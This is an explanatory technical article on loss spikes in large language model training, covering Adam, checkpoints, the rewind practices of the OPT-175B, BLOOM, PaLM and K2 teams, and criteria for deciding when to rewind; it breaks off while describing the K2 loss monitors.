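# Rewinding large-model training runs after loss spikes without diagnosing them

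## What a loss spike is and what rewinding a run restores

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a neural network's training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data. In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly for weeks or months. When the loss of a large language model jumps, engineers often rewind the run by loading a copy of the model saved before the jump and training on from there, sometimes after leaving out some data or lowering the learning rate. They usually do this without knowing what caused the spike, and often they never find out. Bekman and Foreman (2024) collected loss curves from many runs in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* and warned that most of their explanations were educated guesses. Hugging Face's engineers likewise admit in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of training a 3-billion-parameter model, that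 they do not fully understand training instabilities, though they know these become more frequent at scale.

### One training step

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, or parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next, and repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times.

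A step begins with a batch, a set of text sequences that the training program takes from the data. The model computes its predictions for the whole batch, and the program compares them with the actual text to get the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $N$ for the number of tokens the model has to predict, $x_i$ for one of those tokens, $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before it in its sequence, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives it. The loss would be zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

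The program then computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight alone were increased. The optimizer, the rule for changing the weights, adjusts each one slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Engineers usually raise it from near zero during the warmup, which is the first few thousand steps, then hold it steady or let it decline.

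*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report of the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a project whose largest model has about 375 billion parameters. That model trained for 450,000 steps in two phases, with 33.6 million tokens per batch, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. The learning rate rose to 0.00014 over the first 4,500 steps. Near the end of the first phase the loss averaged 0.88, which, if the logarithm is the natural one, corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the correct token. In one spike the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. Guessing evenly among the 250,624 tokens of the vocabulary would give a loss of 12.4, so during that spike the model did worse than blind guessing because it gave high probability to wrong tokens.

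Each step uses a new batch of text, so the loss depends on the batch as well as on the model. An unusually difficult batch raises the loss even when nothing is wrong with the weights.

### Adam's update rule

Most large language models of the past decade learned with Adam or a close variant of it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the optimizer to keep two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

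$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,g_t + \beta_1\,m_{t-1}$$
$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 + \beta_2\,v_{t-1}$$
$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$
$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The gradient at step $t$ is $g_t$. The first average, $m_t$, smooths the direction of movement. The second, $v_t$, is the second-moment estimate and tracks how large recent gradients have been. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how slowly old gradients fade from each average. Both averages start at zero, so they would be too small early on without the division in the third line, where the superscript $t$ in $\beta_1^t$ and $\beta_2^t$ is an exponent. The learning rate is $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each weight is updated separately in this way.

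Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ cancels the scale of the gradients, so if every gradient became a hundred times larger, the updates would stay almost the same. Kingma and Ba show that a single update to a weight is roughly bounded by the learning rate. The loss can still rise sharply, because billions of weights can each move a small distance in a bad direction. The later section on causes explains how this happens.

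One unusual gradient stays in the optimizer's averages for many steps. If a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$ as in both the K2-Horizon run and Meta's 2022 OPT-175B run, each update equals the learning rate. When a single gradient of 1.0 arrives, the first average rises to 0.109 and the second to 0.0501, whose square root is 0.224. The update is therefore only about half the learning rate, although the gradient is a hundred times larger than usual. Twenty steps later, with the gradient back at 0.01 throughout, the update is still only about a sixth of the learning rate, because the outlier fades from the second average more slowly than from the first. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, which Kingma and Ba recommended as a default, the outlier's contribution to the second average would take nearly 700 steps to halve.

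Large runs add weight decay and gradient clipping to the basic rule. Weight decay, in the variant AdamW, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With gradient clipping, if the norm of the gradient (its overall length) exceeds a threshold, the program scales the whole gradient down to that threshold before updating the averages. In the large *K2-Horizon* run, the threshold was 1.0, and clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second.

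### Spikes that recover and spikes that do not

Since the loss wobbles at every step, a spike needs a definition that separates it from the ordinary noise. The *K2-Horizon* team compared each loss $y_t$ with the median $\tilde y_t$ over a trailing window of 1% of the run:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \tilde y_t}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the losses in the window and the rolling median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. One spike in the first phase lifted the loss for a single step from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07, a rise of about fifteen times the usual fluctuation. With the same fluctuation, a rise of about 0.06 would be enough to count as a spike.

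That spike recovered by itself, as many do, and training continued unaffected. Half of the first-phase spikes that remain in the finished model's history lasted four steps or fewer. Others take much longer to come down, so Bekman and Foreman distinguish fast from slow recovery. A spike's height is a poor predictor of how quickly it will recover. They show an experiment with a 13-billion-parameter model in which the loss recovered quickly from every spike, including some enormous ones.

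In a second kind of spike, the loss comes back down but settles at a higher level than before. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, had one in its 32-billion-parameter run in 2025, after many spikes from which the loss had recovered. The jump was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss did not return to its old plateau, and the engineer who wrote up the episode did not know why.

A run diverges when its loss rises and does not recover by itself. This can happen after a spike. Bekman and Foreman show one attempt to train a 104-billion-parameter model in which the loss jumped, began to recover and then rose again. Other attempts at the same model diverged without a spike.

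These distinctions depend on what happens after the jump, so an engineer who rewinds early may never learn which kind it was. At step 84,114 of the first phase, the loss of the large *K2-Horizon* model began to rise from about 0.9, reaching 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still above its baseline at step 84,547, where that stretch of training ended. The run resumed from just after step 82,000 and passed step 84,114 without a spike. It is unknown whether the loss would have come down on its own.

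A lasting rise in training loss does not necessarily mean the model is damaged. The *Marin 32B Retrospective* describes a run in which training loss rose late and stayed high, while the loss on separate evaluation text did not change. The engineers traced the rise to poor shuffling, which had put similar texts close together, so the data had changed but the model was fine.

### What a checkpoint holds

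A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run that includes more than the model's weights. To continue the run as if it had never stopped, the program also needs everything else that affects the next step.

| Part | What it does when restored |
|---|---|
| Weights | Bring back the model's predictions as they were at the saved step |
| Optimizer state ($m_t$ and $v_t$ for every weight) | Gives the next updates the direction and scale they would have had |
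| Step count | Puts the learning rate at the right point of its schedule and sets Adam's early correction |
| Position in the data | Makes the program continue with the next batch, without repeats or gaps |
| State of the random-number generators | Reproduces random choices, such as which activations dropout switches off |
| Loss scale, in some 16-bit runs | Keeps very small gradients from rounding to zero |

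The optimizer state can be much larger than the model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) kept OPT-175B's weights in 16-bit numbers and Adam's state in 32-bit numbers. At 175 billion parameters, the weights take about 0.35 terabytes and Adam's two averages alone take 1.4 terabytes. These sizes are one reason teams do not keep every checkpoint. The *K2-Horizon* team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, deleted most of the older ones during the run, and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation.

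A restart can restore some parts of the saved state and leave out others. For the second phase of its large run, the same team loaded only the weights, discarded the optimizer state and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, compared with 0.88 at the end of the first phase, but the team had also changed the data, so the difference does not isolate the effect of discarding the optimizer state.

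When Marin's spikes became unmanageable at step 80,000, its engineers rebuilt the optimizer state using the record of update sizes from the last good checkpoint, and left the model's architecture unchanged. The gradients calmed down for a few thousand steps, then the spikes returned, which the engineers took as a sign that the trouble lay deeper in the model. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports a similar result. The researchers skipped any batch whose loss lay more than 7 standard deviations from a rolling 1,000-step window, and restored the optimizer to its previous state or the one before that. New spikes followed in both cases. The researchers concluded that the instability was in the weights and the optimizer state, and that no individual batch had caused it. However, they went back only one or two states, so the experiment doesn't show what restoring a much earlier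 checkpoint would have done.

A full checkpoint from before the spike restores the averages and the weights together, including anything in them that was already going wrong. Bekman and Foreman think this is common. In their view, the problem often starts many steps before it appears in the loss, and the batch just before the spike tends to look ordinary.

### Restart, rollback and replay

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, and the engineers stop it as soon as its loss spikes at step 1,140. The latest checkpoint is from step 1,000. Resuming from that checkpoint is a restart, while resuming from any earlier one is a rollback.

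| Action | Resumes from | Steps discarded | Tokens to train again, at 33.6 million per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 1,000 | 140 | 4.7 billion |
| Rollback | 750 | 390 | 13.1 billion |
| Deeper rollback | 500 | 640 | 21.5 billion |

After the restart, the step counter returns to 1,000 and the run goes through steps 1,001 to 1,140 again. This second pass is called a replay. The 140 discarded steps form an erased branch, which contributes nothing to the final model's weights. The segments that lead to the final model make up the accepted trajectory. A published loss curve that shows only the accepted trajectory therefore doesn't show spikes on erased branches.

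The rollback to step 750 also discards 250 steps that looked healthy. Discarding them is necessary if the trouble began at step 900, but wasteful if it began at step 1,130. If nobody reacts until step 1,270, a restart loads the latest checkpoint, from step 1,250, which was saved after the spike. Restoring the model from before the spike then requires a rollback to an earlier checkpoint.

Some restarts follow hardware failures, and others follow problems with the loss. Machines fail often in a cluster of a thousand processors, and after such failures Zhang and colleagues removed the faulty machines and resumed training OPT-175B from the last saved checkpoint. When the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. A rewind is a restart or rollback made because of a problem with the loss. After a hardware failure, the engineers could test the machines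 and remove the ones that failed, but a jump in the loss can seldom be fixed by replacing a part.

Rewinding a training run resembles revert-first practice in software operations, where engineers undo a suspect change to restore a failing service before looking for the cause. Both return a system to an earlier working state and postpone the explanation. A later section describes the conditions under which reverting first works.

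When teams postpone diagnosing a loss spike, they often never do it. According to Bekman and Foreman's *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (2024), the team behind Google's PaLM model dealt with dozens of spikes by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batches it suspected, and did not find the root cause. If training runs smoothly after such a rewind, there are several possible explanations. The skipped batches may have been harmful, or harmful only to the model in the state it was in. The spike may have depended on tiny rounding differences, which vary from one pass to the next when thousands of processors add up numbers in a different order. Or the cause may still be there and produce another spike later. The loss curve looks the same in all these cases on the day after the rewind, so its return to normal doesn't show why the spike happened.

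## What the OPT-175B, BLOOM and PaLM teams did

Meta, the BigScience collaboration and Google each published a language model of more than 170 billion parameters in 2022, and their accounts of training are the best-known early records of rewinding. Meta's engineers lowered the learning rate when they rewound OPT-175B, while Google's skipped data when they rewound PaLM. BigScience's engineers tried both remedies on a trial model, abandoned that model, and then trained BLOOM with very little trouble.

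The OPT-175B and BLOOM runs are documented much more fully than PaLM's. Meta kept a 114-page logbook, and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the logbook and the team's other notes. BigScience published chronicles of its trials and its final run. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, includes all of these but has no entry for PaLM, and descriptions of PaLM's spikes are brief.

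### OPT-175B: false starts and full runs

Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper, described the project at a workshop in December 2022. Teague published unofficial notes of her talk in *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022). Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that uninterrupted training would take 33 days, which left about two months for design and tuning.

The engineers spent the first month on about ten false starts. They reduced the weight decay, moved toward the settings OpenAI had reported for GPT-3, and adjusted gradient clipping, often returning to an earlier configuration. They traced one problem to a bug in the code that split the model's weight matrices across GPUs.

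Zhang and colleagues also tried to keep out data that might destabilize training before the large run began. They used only some parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. They left out the others because these tended to cause spikes in the gradient norm of a 1.3-billion-parameter model or seemed unsuitable for other reasons. The large model still diverged when trained on the remaining data.

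Run 11 was the first attempt at a full training run. According to Teague, the team stopped and restarted it several times, lowered the clipping threshold, replaced the GeLU activation function with ReLU, and changed how the model encodes word positions. The instabilities came back in Run 12. Training ran from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. It took 63 days, nearly twice the 33 that the engineers had calculated, partly because of divergences and partly because machines failed.

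### The loss scalar and the activation norms

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the loss scalar tended to crash to zero and the norm of the final layer's activations tended to spike.

The loss scalar exists because of the number format. OPT-175B's weights were in fp16, a 16-bit format that, as *Lessons from OPT logbook* lists, spends 5 bits on a number's exponent and 10 on its precision. The largest number it can hold is 65,504, and anything much smaller than 0.00000006 rounds to zero. Many gradients are that small. To keep them, the program multiplies the loss by a number $S$, the loss scalar, before it computes the gradients, and divides by $S$ before the optimizer uses them:

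$$g = \frac{1}{S}\,\nabla_\theta\big(S \cdot L(\theta)\big)$$

In exact arithmetic, $S$ would make no difference. In fp16, small gradients round to zero if $S$ is too low, and large ones overflow to infinity if it is too high, because the format's largest finite value is 65,504. OPT-175B used dynamic loss scaling, which adjusts $S$ during training. If a gradient overflows, the program skips that step's update and lowers $S$, usually by half. After a long stretch without overflow, it raises $S$ again.

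A falling scalar therefore indicates repeated overflow. Ten overflows in a row cut it to about a thousandth of its earlier value, and the weights do not change during those ten steps because the program discards each update. When the scalar is below 1.0, the program is shrinking gradients to fit them into the format, although scaling was meant to enlarge them.

Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. In OPT-175B, a layer's output for one token consists of 12,288 such numbers, and its norm is their overall length:

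$$\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{12288} h_i^2}$$

If each number is about 1 in size, the norm is about 111, and if all of them grow tenfold, so does the norm. Steady growth in the norm brings the network's calculations closer to the limit of fp16, so it can precede a collapse of the loss scalar.

To decide how far back to go, the engineers looked for a checkpoint where the loss scalar was still at least 1.0, which they considered healthy, and after which the activation norms would trend downward instead of growing without bound. The last checkpoint before the loss rose could fail this test, because the loss might still look normal while the scalar was already falling.

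An engineer can read the scalar at any saved step from the log. The later trend of the activation norms is harder to predict, because a run that resumes with a lower learning rate departs from the logged one. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they checked the trend. The most direct way would have been to resume from a candidate checkpoint and watch the norms for a while.

### What Meta changed after a rewind

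The main change was a lower learning rate. The team had planned to raise the rate to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps, then lower it linearly to a tenth of that value over 300 billion tokens, or about 150,000 steps. The peak was twice GPT-3's, although many of OPT-175B's other settings followed GPT-3. After a divergence, the engineers rewound the run and set a lower rate by hand. Zhang and colleagues report that this allowed the run to recover, and that the changes in learning rate clearly affected validation perplexity, a measure of the model's errors on text kept out of training.

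These recoveries do not separate the effect of the lower learning rate from that of the earlier checkpoint. Returning to the checkpoint removed whatever had since built up in the weights and in Adam's averages, and the lower rate made each new update smaller. Either might have been enough in a particular case. To find out, the team would have had to resume from the same checkpoint again without changing the rate, which would have used more of its three months.

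Early in training, the engineers also found that lowering the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 helped with stability. Adam cancels any change that scales all gradients equally, so a lower threshold matters mainly because it shrinks outliers relative to ordinary gradients. For example, if an ordinary gradient has a norm of 0.2 and an outlier has a norm of 5, the outlier enters Adam's averages at five times the ordinary size with a threshold of 1.0, but at only one and a half times with a threshold of 0.3.

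Three further experiments took place in the middle of the run. In the first, the engineers replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps no running averages and simply subtracts the gradient times the learning rate:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t$$

This might have avoided the divergences if Adam's averages had been causing them. But learning stalled quickly and the team went back to AdamW, so the trial gives little evidence about whether the averages were at fault.

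The engineers also reset the loss scalar to a normal value, and the run recovered from some divergences but not others. In the successful cases, the original overflow may have passed but left $S$ so low that useful gradients were rounding to zero. In the others, the weights themselves probably kept producing overflows. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many cases of each kind there were.

Finally, the team moved to a newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's software for splitting a large model across many GPUs. This helped keep the activation norms down and made training faster. Since the new version was meant to train the same model, the improvement suggests some detail of the old code or its arithmetic had contributed to the growth of the activations. The OPT paper does not identify the detail.

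### Hardware restarts and rewinds are separate counts

In the OPT paper, Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts over two months, all after hardware failures rather than loss spikes. Because the engineers replaced more than 100 machines, they estimate that hardware failures also caused 70 or more automatic restarts. That makes at least 105 hardware restarts, or roughly one every 14 hours.

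The 35 restarts reported for OPT-175B were not rewinds in response to the loss, and the paper gives no count of rewinds after divergences. Launay (2022), a contributor to BLOOM, told an audience in France that OPT had gone through "hundreds of restarts, spikes, etc." and attributed them to fp16. His figure combines restarts and spikes, and it is larger than any count in the paper. Using fp16 could explain many of the divergences, but not the GPU failures.

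The Meta team did not isolate a cause for the divergences. According to Teague, the engineers had no formal process for experiments and made most decisions by debate, and problems at full size were often hard to reproduce in smaller models. A related model with 66 billion parameters was even less stable than OPT-175B. It was smaller and, according to the OPT paper, had a lower peak learning rate (0.00008 instead of 0.00012), so neither size nor learning rate explains the instability by itself. In the discussion after the talk, the choice of fp16 over bf16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range, was described as an oversight.

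### BigScience's failed 104-billion-parameter trials

BigScience had already met the same difficulty in the second half of 2021, when its engineers spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model, also in fp16, before training BLOOM. BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) includes uploads from September 24, and the latest is from November 30. The model's specification, *tr8 104B wide*, includes a warning that much of it was no longer correct because the engineers changed the model so often to deal with instabilities.

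The engineers' summary notes, *Lessons learned*, describe how they rewound a run. They rolled it back to the last checkpoint before the instability, then either skipped the data from the unstable stretch or resumed with a different learning rate. The notes give the example of skipping steps 8,401 to 8,800, so a single intervention could drop 400 batches. The training program normally blocked learning-rate changes once training had started, but an override option made it recalculate the schedule from the new settings.

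Halving the learning rate from 0.00006 to 0.00003 helped for a time. That attempt then hit a huge spike at about step 11,500, and the loss took about 2,000 steps to come back down. The team put the attempt on hold and tried other approaches. The loss also returned to its earlier level after some other huge spikes, but more often it did not. The curves in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* show repeated restarts, each of which made a little progress before the model diverged again.

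The engineers also changed the random seed, which determines the order of the data, among other things. This usually just moved the problem to another point in the run. They noted that a new seed might work in some cases where skipping data had worked. This weakens the evidence that the skipped data was harmful. If reordering the batches can help as much as removing them, skipping may have worked because it changed the sequence of updates.

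Several other measures failed. Lowering Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.95 did not help, and neither did a longer warmup, a different ratio of width to depth, or curriculum learning, in which training starts with easier material. Another failed measure targeted overflow in the attention layers, where the model compares tokens with one another by multiplying two matrices, $Q$ and $K$. The usual formula divides the product by the square root of $d$, the number of components in each vector. The engineers divided each matrix before multiplying, which gives the same result with smaller intermediate numbers:

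$$\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d} = \left(\frac{Q}{d^{1/4}}\right)\left(\frac{K}{d^{1/4}}\right)^{\!\top}$$

The runs still diverged, so overflow in this one product cannot have been the whole problem.

Two measures that did help had to be in place before the first training step. One was to start from smaller random weights. The engineers set the standard deviation of the initial weights by a formula based on the model's width, which was 11,600:

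$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5 \times 11600}} \approx 0.006$$

Megatron's default standard deviation for the initial weights was 0.02, more than three times as large as 0.006. According to the notes, the smaller value made a huge difference to stability. But OPT-175B also started from 0.006 and still diverged repeatedly, so small initial weights are not enough to prevent divergence.

The other was a layer norm directly after the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers $x$. A layer norm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the list and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_x$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $b$:

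$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma_x} + b$$

The BLOOM team added a layer norm after the embedding layer to keep the numbers entering the first layer within a stable range. They got the idea while experimenting with an embedding module from another software library, and saw that it greatly reduced the spikes that a run could not recover from. The layer norm has its own weights, so the engineers could add it only at the start of a run, not when rewinding to an existing checkpoint.

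The 104B model never trained successfully. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the attempt a complete failure but says the engineers learned a lot from it.

### BLOOM-176B

BigScience (2022) started training the final BLOOM model on March 11, 2022, on a French public supercomputer with 416 GPUs, 32 of them spares. The run took about three and a half months. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* reports one loss spike, from which the run recovered in 200 steps, and mentions no rewind. Muennighoff's *Update training statistics* lists the final checkpoint at 95,000 steps, so the recovery took about 0.2% of the run.

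BLOOM had about 70% more parameters than the trial model, and its peak learning rate was 0.00006, the rate the engineers had halved in the trials. So neither a smaller model nor a lower peak rate can explain the improvement. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* attributes it to the switch from fp16 to bf16, much cleaner data, and the layer norm added after the embedding.

Both formats use 16 bits. Bf16 uses 8 of them for the exponent and only 7 for precision, so it has the same range as the 32-bit format fp32 but coarser steps. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart in bf16 and 0.001 apart in fp16. But bf16 can hold numbers with more than 30 digits, while fp16 already overflows at 256 times 256, which is 65,536. Hugging Face explains that coarse steps do little harm because training corrects small errors as it goes and the optimizer updates a separate fp32 copy of the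 weights.

Because bf16 has a wider range than fp16, it makes loss scaling largely unnecessary. Teams that train in bf16 usually don't use loss scaling, so they don't have the signal Meta's engineers used to choose restart points.

The evidence for bf16 comes from more than one project. Hugging Face reports that the Megatron and DeepSpeed teams, who had trained a 530-billion-parameter model, also advised against fp16. The collapse of OPT-175B's loss scalar is further evidence for it. But overflow only shows that some numbers had become too large for the format, not what made them grow. bf16's wider range may have let BLOOM tolerate growth that would have stopped an fp16 run, without removing its cause.

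Cleaner data and the embedding layer norm have less support of this kind. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied the layer norm in a separate comparison, but it used 1.3-billion-parameter models and measured how well they handled new tasks without examples, not stability at 100 billion parameters.

The engineers also changed how they set BLOOM's starting weights, using a formula from the 530-billion-parameter project that gives a standard deviation of 0.0048 for BLOOM's width of 14,336. One of them later considered this a crucial reason for the smooth run. Because BigScience made all four changes at once, we can't tell from BLOOM's success how much each contributed, or whether one alone would have made the 104B run succeed. To find out, BigScience would have had to repeat the failed run with one change at a time, but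 the engineers had already spent months of computing time on that model and wanted to train a larger one.

### PaLM

PaLM has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as OPT-175B or BLOOM, and Google trained it in roughly two months. Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led the training, spoke at the same 2022 workshop as Zhang. According to Teague's notes, the loss spiked periodically, and the spikes seemed to coincide with particular batches of data. The engineers halted the run, resumed from a point before the suspect batch and skipped a few batches. They also found that weight decay helped with stability.

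In *PaLM* (2022), Chowdhery and colleagues report that they resumed from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, far more than the "few" in Teague's notes. PaLM's batches grew from about 1 million to 4 million tokens over the run, so each rewind covered about 100 to 400 million tokens of training, and each skip covered about 200 million to 2 billion tokens of data.

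Accounts differ on the number of spikes. Chowdhery and colleagues, who trained PaLM, report roughly 20, which would mean about one every three days. Bekman and Foreman mention dozens in their guide to instabilities, but that may just be loose wording.

Teague's notes call the procedure a deterministic restart and replay. In a deterministic run, the same checkpoint and data always produce identical updates, so rewinding PaLM without changing anything would have reproduced the spike at the same step. The engineers skipped batches, which let them leave the learning rate, the optimizer and the model unchanged. Their intervention was narrower than Meta's, which combined an earlier checkpoint with a new learning rate.

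Skipping removes the suspected batches, but it also changes what data the model trains on at that point, so a smooth replay does not prove that the skipped text was harmful. The PaLM team tested the skipped batches separately, in an experiment that a later section describes.

Despite BLOOM's smooth run, bf16 does not prevent loss spikes, since PaLM used the format throughout and still had about 20. It may be more effective against the divergence that Meta and BigScience saw in fp16, in which numbers grew until they overflowed.

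*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) has since shown how a spike can arise in a model with only two parameters, where training steps that are too large for a steep part of the loss landscape overshoot until they reach a gentler part. Teams training large models still rewind. In the first phase of the large *K2-Horizon* run, 69% of the spike episodes were on branches that the team later discarded by resuming from an earlier checkpoint. The table shows what each earlier team saw and did.

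| Run | Signal | Rewind | Change | Cause stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Diverging loss, with a collapsing loss scalar and growing activation norms | To an earlier checkpoint with a loss scalar of at least 1.0, after which the norms fell | Lower learning rate; early in training, clipping at 0.3 instead of 1.0 | No, only a correlation between the signals |
| BigScience 104B | Spikes without full recovery, and slow divergence without spikes | To the last checkpoint before the instability | Skipped data, a lower learning rate or a new seed | Suspected (fp16 and poor data), but not tested separately |
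| BLOOM-176B | One spike, over in 200 steps | None reported | None reported | No |
| PaLM | About 20 spikes, or "dozens" | To about 100 steps before the spike | Skipped the suspected data | No, only an apparent link to particular batches |

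## Deciding whether a spike calls for a rewind

When the loss spikes, engineers can rewind immediately or wait to see whether it comes down on its own. BLOOM's loss spiked once and recovered in 200 steps, so rewinding would have discarded training unnecessarily. In BigScience's earlier 104-billion-parameter trials, the loss more often failed to recover, and waiting added to the training that the team later discarded.

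A rough calculation shows how long it is worth waiting. Let $c$ be the number of steps an immediate rewind would discard, $w$ the number of steps the engineers wait, and $p$ the chance that the loss will not have recovered by then. A spike that does recover may still leave some damage, so let $h$ be the number of training steps needed to make up for it. On average, waiting is cheaper when

$$p\,(c+w) + (1-p)\,h < c$$

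If a run saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, a spike begins on average about 125 steps after the latest one, so $c$ is about 125. If recovered spikes do no damage, engineers can wait up to 1,125 steps when $p$ is 10%, 125 steps when it is 50%, and 13 steps when it is 90%. The formula assumes that a rewind would work. It also leaves out the time needed to relaunch the run, which is another reason to wait. In practice, the hard part is estimating $p$ and $h$ from the first few steps of a spike.

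### Narrow and wide spikes

In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on models including the 290-billion-parameter Ling-Plus, Ant Group's Ling Team classifies spikes by how long they last. It reports that narrow spikes last only a few steps and have little effect on the model, while wide spikes last longer and can destabilize training, sometimes lowering benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing. In the formula, $h$ is close to zero for a narrow spike and may be very large for a wide one.

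The Ling Team also describes how a wide spike can do lasting damage. Ling-Plus is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. During a wide spike, surging gradients disrupt the router, so some experts receive far too many tokens and others too few, and this imbalance tends to grow. The loss is therefore only one sign of trouble, and the team also monitored how the router distributed tokens.

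*K2-V2* (2025), the report on a 70-billion-parameter predecessor of K2-Horizon, similarly recommends judging a spike by its width as well as its height. The K2 Team rewound the run only for wide spikes, because these had sometimes hurt performance on downstream tasks. K2-V2 is not a mixture-of-experts model, so the harm cannot always come from a router.

In the most serious cases, the loss never comes back down. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes such spikes in MIST, a group of chemistry models. If nobody noticed and corrected the spike, training continued but the model failed to converge. The researchers also computed the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrices, a measure of how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. Immediately after the spike, the variance of this value collapsed in the feed-forward layers but stayed about the same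 in the attention layers. Checking for this change could help engineers tell whether a spike has changed the model, although the result may not carry over from chemistry models to language models.

These accounts agree that width matters, but they rest on what the teams saw during their own runs. To measure the damage from a spike that recovers, a team would have to train two copies from the same checkpoint, one through the spike and one around it, and compare them much later. The K2-65B team did a small part of this. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that they let training run a few steps past each of two large spikes before rewinding, and published the resulting checkpoints for other researchers to study. A few steps are enough to record how a spike begins, but not to show whether the model would have recovered.

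Another practical drawback of using width as a criterion is that nobody can know it when the spike begins. A narrow spike and a wide one may look identical for the first three steps. The Ling Team's response partly avoids this problem. When its program detects a spike, it skips that step's update and saves the data to retry later. If the spike persists on the retry, the program lowers the learning rate for that step. A false alarm therefore wastes about one step instead of a hundred or more.

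The program can skip an update because it computes the loss before it changes the weights. But a high loss may result from earlier updates, which skipping the next one does not undo. This may be why skipping failed in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. The Ling Team reports no wide spikes after combining skipping with other measures to stabilize the router, so its results don't show how much skipping achieved alone.

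### Measuring a spike against recent noise

To judge either height or width, engineers need to know where the spike starts and ends. The K2 Team used the z-score defined earlier, which it had introduced for K2-V2. For the single-step spike in *K2-Horizon*, from 0.89 to 1.07, $z$ was about 15, which gives the size of the usual fluctuation:

$$z = \frac{1.07 - 0.89}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}} \approx 15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD} \approx \frac{0.18}{15} = 0.012$$

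The median absolute deviation was therefore about 0.008, so half of the recent losses lay within that distance of the median. At this noise level, a spike episode starts above a loss of about 0.95 ($z = 5$) and can end only below about 0.914 ($z = 2$). The gap between the two limits keeps a single spike from being counted as several when the loss fluctuates.

The team used medians because spikes would distort a mean and a standard deviation. The window covers 1% of the run, or 2,100 steps in the first phase. Suppose a wide spike has put 151 losses of 3.0 into that window. The mean rises from 0.89 to about 1.04 and the standard deviation from 0.012 to about 0.55, so a new spike would have to reach nearly 3.8 to lie five standard deviations above the mean. The median and the median absolute deviation barely move, so the threshold based on them stays below 0.96.

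In the first phase, the spikes that remain in the finished model's history were typically short but far above the noise, with a median peak of about $z = 17$ and a maximum of about $z = 950$. These are only the spikes that the run survived. Many others were on branches that the team discarded, where a rewind cut the spike short, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted. The surviving spikes are therefore not enough to conclude that most spikes pass quickly and that $p$ is small.

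The team used the z-score to count spikes after training, not to decide when to rewind. In a live monitor, it would be unreliable for detecting lasting increases in loss. If the loss jumps and stays high, the rolling median reaches the new level once the higher losses fill more than half of the window, which takes about 1,050 steps here. After that, the higher loss no longer raises the score. A small permanent jump can also go undetected from the start, because a rise from 0.89 to 0.93 is only about $z = 3$.

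### The K2 loss monitors

To decide when to rewind, the K2 Team used a simpler test that combines height and width. In *K2-V2*, the program looks at the last $w$ losses and rewinds the run if two conditions hold:

$$\min(y_{t-w+1},\dots,y_t) > T_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \max(y_{t-w+1},\dots,y_t) > T_{\max}$$

The first condition requires the loss to stay above a floor for the whole window, which excludes brief spikes. The second requires at least one large value, which excludes a loss that is slightly high but stable.

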